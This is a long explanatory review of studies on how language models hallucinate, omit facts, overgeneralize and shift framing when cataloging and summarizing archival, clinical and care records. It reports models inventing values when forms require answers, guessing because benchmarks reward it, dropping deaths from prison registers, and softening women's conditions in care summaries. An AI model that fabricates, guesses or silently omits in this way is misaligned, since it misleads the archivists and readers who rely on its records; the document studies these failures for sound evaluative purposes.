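In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to the way developers train and grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p therefore averages p points per question by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores better however small p is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Tuning models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

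They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the instructions. If t is the confidence the model should have before it answers, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 40 percent sure that a photograph dates from 1956. Under ordinary grading it should write 1956, because the expected score of 0.4 is higher than the zero it would get for a blank. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 and the model should leave the date blank.

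Kalai and colleagues also give a statistical reason why a model makes errors before anyone grades it. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. If a fifth of those facts appear there just once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Archives are full of such facts, and many have never appeared in any training text.

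*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations in addition to the grading account. The first is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement over accuracy. The second is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof is not a major concern for archivists. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. In many catalog fields, a blank is acceptable.

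The form can also encourage fabrication. A person writing a paragraph about a photograph can leave out the date without drawing attention to it, but an empty date field is conspicuous. Developers sometimes instruct models to fill such gaps. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, the prompt instructs the model to fill a required field with the form's default value or, where there is a fixed list, the first option if it cannot find the real value. If an archive's alphabetical list of languages began with Afrikaans, a model following this rule could record every illegible letter as written in Afrikaans.

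Some benchmarks don't reward guessing. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from business documents, gives a model credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it and deducts credit for inventing one.

### Does permission to answer "unknown" help?

ChatGPT-4o's "unknown" and blank values were usually correct. In the 4-H test, 75 of the 140 records contained at least one, and on average about 81 percent of these values were correct, meaning that the item did not supply the information. But the model used them too rarely, with about 1.5 per record compared with roughly four inaccurate values. Records with an "unknown" were also no more accurate overall than records without one, so a reviewer cannot take a correct blank as a sign that the other fields are accurate.

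Wise and colleagues did not test whether models would have left more blanks if given explicit permission. The best evidence on that comes from a study of social media posts rather than archives. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models posts with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and asked how people had reacted. The only honest answer was that there was no evidence. The models answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a form where every field was required. The table gives the share of trials in which each model made up a reaction.

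| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 always invented details when it had no alternative, and almost never did otherwise. Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation instead. Opus refused in 39 of 53. Refusing is honest, but cataloging software that expects a completed form would probably treat it as a failure.

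The option made little difference for most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This matters for archives that cannot send confidential files to an outside company, because they may have to use such a model. However, all nine models were fairly small, and the largest used the option in 40 percent of trials. In a further test, software forced five of these models to follow the form but still allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. In 203 trials, they never chose it for the three fields that described the reaction.

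Telling models not to infer people's feelings cut fabrication in prose from 39 to 4 percent. But when the models had to fill in required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six that Usman tried, including GPT-5.5.

The type of field also mattered. In a second set of trials, the input was a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list, usually based on details such as the ticket's priority. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field took free text and the model could write that none was available. If an archive's software requires a choice from a list, as it might for language or type of item, the list should include "unknown".

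These percentages can't be assumed to hold for archives. Sonnet invented the public's reaction in 90 percent of trials with required fields but never invented anything about the customer, so a model's behavior on one kind of material is a poor guide to its behavior on another. An archive can easily run its own version of the test by counting how often the model supplies a date or creator for items where that information is known to be unrecoverable.

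### Some fields are much riskier than others

The largest body of evidence by field comes from the Library of Congress, which began testing automatic cataloging of ebooks in August 2022. The Library of Congress' *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?*, an interview from November 2024, describes the early phases. The team started with about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English, and compared the models' output with the catalogers' existing records. It set a quality threshold of 95 percent on the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the catalogers' values that the model also produced:

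F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only one field, the Library's own control number, met the threshold. Language models scored up to 90 percent on some other fields but 26 percent on subject headings. Annif, a subject-indexing tool from the National Library of Finland, reached 35 percent on subjects.

The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* reports the second phase, in which the team tested open models from Mistral on 400 records. Accuracy approached or passed 80 percent for most fields but was again lower for subjects. By August 2025, the project had also tried GPT models. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025) reports up to 99 percent accuracy for title and author and below 50 percent for subject and genre. The Library judged that performance still fell short of the 95 percent needed for full automation.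 The models and measures changed between phases, so the rise from 26 percent to "below 50" is not necessarily progress.

Even the 95 percent threshold is less strict than it sounds. If each of 14 fields is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, about half of all records will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). At 99 percent accuracy per field, about 13 percent of records still will.

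Titles and authors are easier for the models to get right than subject headings because they are printed at the front of the book, and many ebooks also contain a block of ready-made cataloging data. The project team asked how much the models relied on that block, or on the books having been in their training data. A subject heading may not appear anywhere in the book, and the model has to choose the right one from about 450,000 possibilities. About half of the subject terms in the training records occurred only once.

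For the same reason, the 99 percent figure probably does not apply to archives, where a letter or a snapshot has no title page. Creator and date are easy to identify for an ebook, but in the 4-H collection they were among the elements that ChatGPT most often marked as unknown. ChatGPT also had trouble telling creators from contributors and publishers.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Moutran and colleagues at the University of Texas tested models on an architecture magazine and found the same weakness in subject headings. They scored the output for 14 pages on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing which model had produced it. For the five models that worked from page images through an automated connection, the scores average 3.2 for transcription, 3.1 for short summaries, 3.0 for names and 2.3 for subject headings. GPT-4o's transcriptions scored highest, at 3.8. Cover pages scored badly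 for names and summaries, probably because they have so little text.

A wrong heading is not always a fabrication, though. Catalogers at the Library of Congress left about 250 comments on subjects they had judged wrong. They commonly complained that a heading was too broad or too narrow, or had its parts in the wrong order. Such a heading gets no credit in an exact comparison, even if the book is about the subject. Low accuracy can also reflect technical faults. Zavalin and Zavalina (2025), in *Are we there yet?*, found that ChatGPT 4 and two versions of Gemini did poorly on a single web page, but they counted misused fields as errors and also faulted the encoding.

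Free keywords avoid the problem of choosing from a fixed list. Reusens, Adams and Baesens, in *Large language models to make museum archive collections more accessible*, had Meta's Llama generate keywords from curators' descriptions. They found hallucinations, overgeneralizations and outdated language, though less often than people commonly assume, and concluded that the method added significant value. *Letting the Data Speak* (2026), which places the work at the Royal Navy museums, describes the same study less favorably, citing "high error rates". The task was easier than cataloging from scratch because a person had already looked at the object and described it.

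### Human catalogers and newer models

One could object that people make mistakes too. The Library of Congress scored its models against catalogers' records, so whenever the cataloger was wrong, a correct model lost points. The Library also notes in its slides that two catalogers often agree on less than half of a work's subjects. By that standard, a score of 26 percent is poor but not absurd, since a second cataloger might not have reached 50.

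This argument is strong for subject headings but weak for the rest. A sample record in the slides, for a book on television under socialism, has five subject headings, including "Television and politics". Another cataloger might reasonably have chosen three of the five and added one more, without either cataloger making anything up. We can learn little from disagreement over which true heading to use about how often people invent a collection or mistake a company for a man.

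A fair comparison would have archivists describe the same items from scratch and coders score both sets without knowing who wrote which. *ArchiveGPT* (2025) came fairly close. Archaeologists, archivists and laypeople read catalog descriptions of archaeological photographs, some written by experts and some by the model InternVL2, then guessed which were which and rated their quality. Misread text and hallucinations lowered the ratings. But ratings are a risky substitute for checking, because a fabricated detail makes a description more specific, and readers may prefer specific descriptions. Wise and colleagues cite work by Roke in which users preferred machine-written or hybrid metadata to human metadata partly because it was more specific.

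The other reply is that the models are old. ChatGPT-4o and the models in the magazine test date from 2024 or early 2025, and the Slovenian test used services from later in 2025. Newer models should be better at reading handwriting, recognizing a videotape and counting pages, so archivists should rerun these tests before relying on any of the percentages.

Better reading cannot recover information that the item does not contain. No model can tell from a single page which collection it belongs to, so the only correct answer is a blank, and newer models do not reliably leave one. Usman found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up reactions more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both in prose and in the form that let the model opt out of answering. For these fields, what the archive sends with the scan probably matters more than how capable the model is. Wise and colleagues would now include the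 collection's background, source and rights information in the prompt, so that the model could copy it instead of guessing.

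## Omission: what the summary leaves out

A fact missing from a summary is an omission only if the reader needs it. Suppose a page of a prison register lists thirty arrivals, with a note beside one name that the man died in his cell. The summary "Admissions, February 1874, with names, ages and sentences" is enough for someone deciding which volume to order, but it omits the note that a historian of deaths in custody needs.

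To count omissions, researchers therefore decide in advance which facts a summary needs. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers one designated fact, but leaves the choice of fact to someone else. That choice varies a lot without written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two frontier models graded the importance of details from medical consultations and agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although they were a different pair grading different details. A rubric for a prison register could list only name, offense, sentence, outcome and anything in the margin.

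### Why a gap is hard to see

Omissions are harder to check for than false statements because the reviewer has no specific claim to look up. The reviewer has to read the source, decide what the reader needs, and then check whether the summary includes it. For a long case file, this takes most of the work involved in writing the summary.

Language models have trouble identifying what is missing from a text even when they can also see the original. In *AbsenceBench* (June 2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71 percent. When the researchers instead asked three models to find foreign lines that had been inserted, the models scored about 99 percent on poems and at least 86 percent on computer code. Models also did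 worse at finding missing lines when fewer had been removed. This is discouraging for archives, where an otherwise good summary may omit a single important line.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each part of a text to the other parts. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to connect to. Scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports the explanation, but a reviewer can't add placeholders without knowing where the gaps are.

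In newer tests, model judges are still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one fact and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge, all using a GPT model with reasoning turned off, achieved rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one was missing. Having the model list the facts in the source and check each against the note helped, but the more sensitive of the two methods still caught only 37 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of sound ones.

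*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in answer keys, where models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. In model-written keys from a working system with 43,227 scored items, missing answers outnumbered wrongly included ones ten to one.

Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid searching for the gap at all. They alter the designated fact in the source and measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes, according to a language model:

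Δ = average log P(summary token | source) − average log P(summary token | altered source)

One method tests for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring how much the probability a language model gives the summary changes. If a summary of a committee minute gives the cost of a repair as £40, changing £40 to £60 in the minute makes that summary less probable. If the summary omits the cost, its probability should hardly change. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked the summary with an omission as more suspect than the complete one 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. The best conventional check did so 64 percent of the time. But rewording the fact in the source without changing its meaning also changed the score, and once the researchers corrected for this, the simpler version of their method fell to around 60 percent.

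People may not share the models' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. But the experiment tested only patient messages, and a reviewer with a 400-page file may well find omissions harder to catch.

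### How often models omit things

The best counts of omissions come from hospitals. Patient charts resemble institutional case files because many people write them over time and someone later has to act on a summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports feedback from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The feedback was mostly positive, but according to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, the physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The count includes only omissions the physicians noticed, so the real number is probably higher.

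Lin and colleagues looked for omissions more systematically. They trained a model on thousands of hospital stays to predict which sentences in a chart a clinician would include in a summary, then checked whether an AI summary covered the highest-ranked ones. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The clinicians often had to judge single sentences about patients they had never met, and the average would be lower if both had to agree. Still, more than five per summary is a lot for a model that was among the best available in 2025.

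The gap between omissions and fabrications is sometimes smaller. Lin and colleagues also cite a test of GPT-4 on emergency department records in which 47 percent of summaries had omissions and 42 percent had hallucinations. People also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI summary had not omitted important information.

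### The Havana prison registers

The clearest report of omission in historical records comes from the Prison Blueprint, a project run by the universities of Strathclyde, Glasgow and Havana with the National Archive of Cuba. The project works on the registers of the Real Cárcel de La Habana, the royal prison of colonial Havana. The registers cover 1836 to 1898 and record thousands of men, women and children, both free and enslaved, according to the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*.

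*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, September 2026) reports that a language model transcribing notarial handwriting is fast and mostly accurate, and that its characteristic error is omission. It misses a note in the margin, a second offense, or the short line recording that a prisoner died. Sanjurjo leads the project, which has one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow for twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. The team checks the model's readings under a procedure that assumes there will be errors. The transcriptions he shows are of pages from 1839 to 1841.

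Sanjurjo gives no rates and doesn't name the model, so his account can't show how often this happens or whether another model would do better. But he has spent part of almost every working day for a year comparing the output with the pages, and few others have looked at one collection this closely.

Leaving out a second offense makes a repeat offender look like a first-time prisoner. Omissions can also bias totals more than random misreadings do. Misread ages can be too high or too low and may partly cancel out, but omitted deaths always push the death rate down. If 80 of 1,000 prisoners died and the model dropped a quarter of the lines recording those deaths, a historian counting from the transcription would find 60 deaths and report a death rate of 6 percent instead of 8.

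### American University's test of Seeklight

The most useful figures on catalog descriptions come from American University in Washington, D.C., which tried JSTOR's description tool Seeklight on five small collections. *Making Hidden Collections Visible* (Davis, Mundt and Nellis, July 2026) reports the results. Staff reviewed 180 records for protest posters from the 1960s and 1970s and counted how many needed no revision.

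| Field | Records needing no revision, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Title | 174 |
| Description | 152 |
| Creator | 73 |
| Subject headings | 20 |
| Named entities | 5 |

The last two rows look worse than they are. Most of the subject headings were usable but broke Library of Congress conventions, for example by lacking a geographic subdivision. Seeklight also didn't check names against the Library's official list, so staff had to. The creator field was often blank, which is better than the guesses ChatGPT made about the 4-H archive because a reviewer can see that a field is empty.

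An omission is much harder to notice in a fluent description. A 1971 poster advertises an antiwar march with a cartoon by Edward Sorel. Seeklight transcribed the slogan, gave the date and the organizers, noted the artist's signature, and described the drawing as "three men in military and political attire" plotting over a map. The men are Hubert Humphrey, Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon, who is dressed as Napoleon. Nothing in the description is false, but searching its text for Kissinger would not turn up the poster.

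A cataloger has to recognize caricatures to name the three men, and a tool that tries to do the same will sometimes get it wrong. An archive that tells its software never to guess at identities should expect fewer false names and more unnamed people. Which is worse depends on the collection, because many readers could correct a wrong name on a famous politician, but perhaps nobody could correct one on a private person in a family snapshot.

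Seeklight did worst on folders of real-estate appraisals, which staff chose to test its limits. JSTOR had not recommended the tool for whole folders. Seeklight sampled the pages instead of reading them all, and its description of one 111-page object mostly restated the background staff had entered about the collection. The description seemed plausible at first glance. Its 83 words mention appraisals, leases, correspondence and market conditions, but no client, street or year. Many of the neighborhoods in these files no longer exist, so a local historian would search for an address.

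Davis and colleagues are positive about Seeklight overall. They estimate that it has roughly tripled the library's metadata output, even while two key positions were vacant. Its transcriptions of handwritten letters did very well in a preliminary review. Staff also made its records more specific by giving it existing descriptions of individual photographs, though a character limit allows only 15 or 20 images at a time. The library is a charter member of the program and helps JSTOR develop the product, so it is not a neutral tester. But Davis and colleagues report the failures in detail, which makes their favorable findings easier to believe.

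### How facts get lost

A two-sentence description of a long letter has to omit nearly everything, but allowing more length doesn't guarantee that a model will choose better what to include. The folder description had room for an address but contained generalities instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports that the neglect of middle videos was more visible in longer summaries.

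Sampling removes rare facts and keeps common ones. If a tool reads 10 of a folder's 111 pages at random, it has a 91 percent chance of missing a fact that appears on only one page and a 62 percent chance of missing one that appears on five. A fact on half the pages will almost certainly turn up. The description will therefore identify the kind of folder correctly but usually omit what distinguishes it from similar folders.

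A model that receives the whole text can still neglect parts of it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. For each speaker, another model reconstructed the speech using only the summary, and software scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original. A speaker whom the summary ignored would score near zero. The researchers then fitted a curve to the expected score μ, where x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last:

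log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The table gives the scores implied by the published coefficients. For the first three columns of figures, the model summarized the debate in a single step. For the last, it summarized each speech, combined those summaries by theme, and then wrote the final text.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
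| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Most of the gap between opening and later speakers in the Claude models' summaries probably comes from the models themselves, because GPT-5 summarized the same debates and treated speakers much more evenly. Some of the gap could arise because opening speakers in a parliament often have more time and introduce the subject. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias.

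Summarizing in stages raised the middle speaker's score for every model, but with some loss for the first speaker. Claude Sonnet 4's score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38. The method may also be harder to apply to case files, which may lack divisions as clear as the speeches in a debate. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which staged summarizing improved results for scientific papers and worsened them for every other kind of text.

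Models may learn to neglect the middle of a text from their training tasks. According to *Lost in the Middle* (2025), tasks that require recall over a long stretch of text favor the beginning, tasks that depend on recent text favor the end, and training on both leaves recall weakest in the middle.

Newer models show much less of this position effect when they answer questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle of its input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. Moving it changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across four languages, and the small Qwen3-1.7B's by 8. Accuracy varied even less for models that reasoned at length before answering. These results can't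 settle whether the problem has gone away in summaries, because a request for a summary, unlike a question, doesn't specify what to find.

Position effects can also be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of product reviews and news interviews with different parts of their sources. Average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and from 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle. Position effects are less of a concern for an archive that describes single letters than for one that describes long hearings.

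Some facts are lost before summarizing starts. If the transcription lacks a marginal note, the summary will too. The AI services in Hribar's Slovenian test often skipped handwriting altogether. A small medical experiment suggests that later steps seldom restore missing facts. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two AI scribes wrote notes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter had made mistakes. Of nine things the interpreter left out, six were also missing from one product's notes and seven from the other's.

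Models may also leave out unusual details because they learn to produce probable text, which makes an ordinary register entry easier to continue than one with an unexpected death. Sanjurjo's team saw something like this when they asked models for biographies of the prisoners. The biographies kept turning into stories of adversity, striving and redemption, even when the prompts told the models to avoid this. The registers more often record another arrest, a transfer or a fever. This is the least tested of the explanations, and nobody seems to have measured whether models drop unusual entries from historical registers more often than ordinary ones.

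### Archival silence

Historians wrote about what archives leave out long before anyone used language models on them. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts for a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. In the Havana registers, silence entered at the first point. Officials kept the registers to control prisoners, so they recorded a man's age and alleged offense but not his motive.

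A model can add to these silences when it retrieves records. If it omits the line about a prisoner's death, it may leave out the last thing anyone wrote about him. The losses can also be uneven. In the European Parliament study, the summaries represented speakers of languages with less text online less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of that loss may have happened in translation, before any model processed the speech.

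A model trained on archivists' past choices would repeat their omissions. Lin and colleagues used clinicians' summaries to learn what matters, and an archive could use its finding aids the same way. But if earlier archivists rarely named servants or enslaved people, the model would learn to leave them out, and a checker built this way would not flag their absence.

A model can also fill gaps in the record, most clearly where no description exists. American University holds a collection of 191 photographs that a Peace Corps volunteer took in the Gambia in the late 1970s. They came with no information about individual images, and the library would probably have given them low priority. On a first review, Seeklight's descriptions seemed comparable to what a cataloger without inside knowledge would write. They can't name people whom nobody identified, but researchers can now find the pictures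 by what they show. Sanjurjo also credits AI-assisted transcription with making work on the registers in Havana feasible.

Whether a description adds to archival silence therefore depends largely on what readers would have had without it. Even a title like "three men eating watermelon on a bench", which Seeklight gave one image, helps readers if the photograph had no label. But if a register records a prisoner's death in one line and the summary omits it, people who read the summary instead of the page will miss the death.

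## Framing: how wording and selection change the meaning

A framing shift, or change in emphasis, tone or implied judgment, can come from selection, meaning which of the source's topics the summary includes, or from wording, meaning how the summary puts a topic that the source also covers. This invented note by a social worker leaves room for both:

> Mrs. Alder, 84, lives alone. She has fallen three times since March and cannot wash or dress without help. She says she manages well and wants no strangers in the house. Her daughter visits on Sundays.

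A plain summary of the note would be "Mrs. Alder, 84, lives alone, has fallen three times since March and cannot wash or dress without help." A model could instead write "Mrs. Alder, 84, says she manages well and wants no strangers in the house. Her daughter visits weekly." The note supports every claim in the second version, so its precision is 1.0. But a manager with few hours of care to allocate would probably give Mrs. Alder low priority after reading it.

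Wording can have the same effect without dropping a topic, as in this summary: "Despite some recent falls, Mrs. Alder, 84, remains in her own home and needs support with personal care." The record describes three falls since March and a woman who cannot wash or dress by herself. The summary changes these to "some recent falls" and "needs support". A checker would probably accept each phrase as a fair paraphrase, and the summary would also pass a coverage test because it mentions both the falls and the personal care.

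When selection changes the meaning of a record, the summary has often also omitted something important, as when it leaves out the falls. But a summary can also mislead when no single missing detail matters much, if the details it keeps all support the same conclusion.

### Male and female versions of the same care record

The most detailed test of framing in institutional records is Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. It used real notes, much like the one about Mrs. Alder, from assessments in which social workers at a London local authority had briefly described an older person's needs. Rickman made a male and a female version of each note, had four models summarize both, and compared the summaries.

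The test rests on an idea called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is a protected attribute such as gender, and X is everything else about the person. The notation A←a′ means changing the attribute from a to a′ and leaving the rest alone. The condition requires every possible output to be just as likely for Mrs. Alder as for a Mr. Alder with the same falls, daughter and opinion of strangers.

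Kusner and colleagues were thinking of outputs that are easy to compare, such as an insurance premium. Two summaries will nearly always differ somewhere, even if the model has no bias, so Rickman looked for differences in tone, topic and vocabulary across thousands of summaries.

Rickman started with records of 3,046 people and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and texts that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and punctuation and wrote the gender-swapped versions. Rickman dropped any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length, which left 617 pairs. The four models tested were Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Each model summarized both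 versions of every text at six length settings, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Rickman compared topics by counting words from four lists. The male and female inputs used these words equally often, so any gap in the summaries came from the models.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
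| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgments | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, 8 percent more about mental health and 10 percent more about appearance. All three gaps were statistically significant, but none of Llama 3's were.

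Single words show how Gemma's wording differed.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas it began a man's summary with the man himself. At the shorter length settings, this opening probably also leaves less room for a diagnosis.

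Some of the pairs differ sharply. When a note described an 84-year-old man living alone, Gemma wrote that he had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same note described a woman, Gemma wrote that she was independent "despite her limitations" and able to maintain her personal care. In another pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

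The two older models' summaries for men and women differed mostly in which details they included. BART included in one woman's summary that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the man's. T5 mentioned gardening 25 times for men and never for women.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for one sex. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all the models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis that the note did not. So the gap in Gemma's output came mainly from leaving out or softening women's conditions, which a test for fabrication alone would miss.

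### How large the effect is

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex. "Unable" appeared about ten times per hundred summaries of men and seven or eight times per hundred of women. "Complex" appeared 4.5 times per hundred for men and 2.8 for women. Most women's summaries were therefore probably much like the men's, and the examples above are among the clearest cases. The average differences are small, but a care manager reads one person's summary, where the difference can be whether a diagnosis is mentioned.

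Scores for tone gave weaker evidence. Rickman used two automatic sentiment measures, and both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, by 0.007 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two measures barely agreed (a correlation of 0.09), and neither was trained on health or care records. A third measure scored otherwise identical notes differently depending on the person's gender, so Rickman discarded it. A cheerful description of someone's frailty can also lower her priority for care, so a more positive tone isn't a benefit in these summaries.

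The topic counts may also be less certain than they look. The statistical test treats every word as independent, but six summaries of the same note tend to repeat the same words. The single-word results are more reliable because each word also had to pass a second test that accounted for which note it came from. Rickman got similar results from about 400 invented case notes, which he published with his code.

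Llama 3 tidied the notes and swapped the genders in them before summarizing them, so it was working from its own prose. It's hard to know whether this helped it get a clean result. Rickman also notes that other research supports his ranking of the two newer models, while a study using Wikipedia content found more gender bias in Llama 3.

Nobody in the study made a decision about care, so it can't show that women would receive less care. Real case files are also far longer than 500 words and more likely to mention the subjects that Rickman had to exclude, such as domestic violence, where a person's gender may properly affect the summary.

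### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Rickman's test on care records with a current model. The closest published work applies the same method to other material. *HALF* (2025) includes a test in which each model writes one-sentence summaries of news articles, using 683 pairs that differ only in the gender of the people in them. The summary should name the main person and introduce no unrelated gendered content. This check is useful for a catalog, but a model could pass it and still write that a man "is unable" to do what a woman "requires assistance" with.

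*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) uses swapped pairs to study emergency triage, where a model judges how urgently a patient needs attention. The main comparison changes both the patient's gender and first name. Another condition changes only the gender, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which helps separate the effect of gender from the effect of the name. Names in old records often suggest religion, class or ethnicity, so archivists could adapt this method by changing only the name.

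There is some evidence that newer models still treat the sexes differently. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports stable biases that vary from model to model, although it tested how models interpret clinical information, not how they summarize it. Llama 3 and Gemma came out within months of each other but behaved quite differently, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its bias. An archive would have to test the model it plans to use, which is manageable with Rickman's code and a few hundred of the archive's own short records.

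### Claims that grow broader

Summaries can also make a finding sound more general than it was. Suppose a school doctor reported in 1911 that 22 of the 40 children he had examined were underweight. The summary "Children in the district were underweight" is shorter and reads naturally, but it extends a finding about 40 children to the thousands in the district.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

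- made an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, so that a result from one sample seemed to hold generally
- recommended an action

They then compared each summary with the original. If a summary had a broad conclusion and the original did not, they counted this as an overgeneralization.

For the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The odds were about nine times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B, while none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Most often, the models changed a quantified claim to an unquantified one, as in the example of the 40 children.

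Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies did not reduce broad conclusions in its summaries of medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the model's summaries with a simple prompt, 75 when the prompt asked it to work step by step, and 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

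Human experts did much better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek, not Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, so the gap between the experts and the best model was probably smaller.

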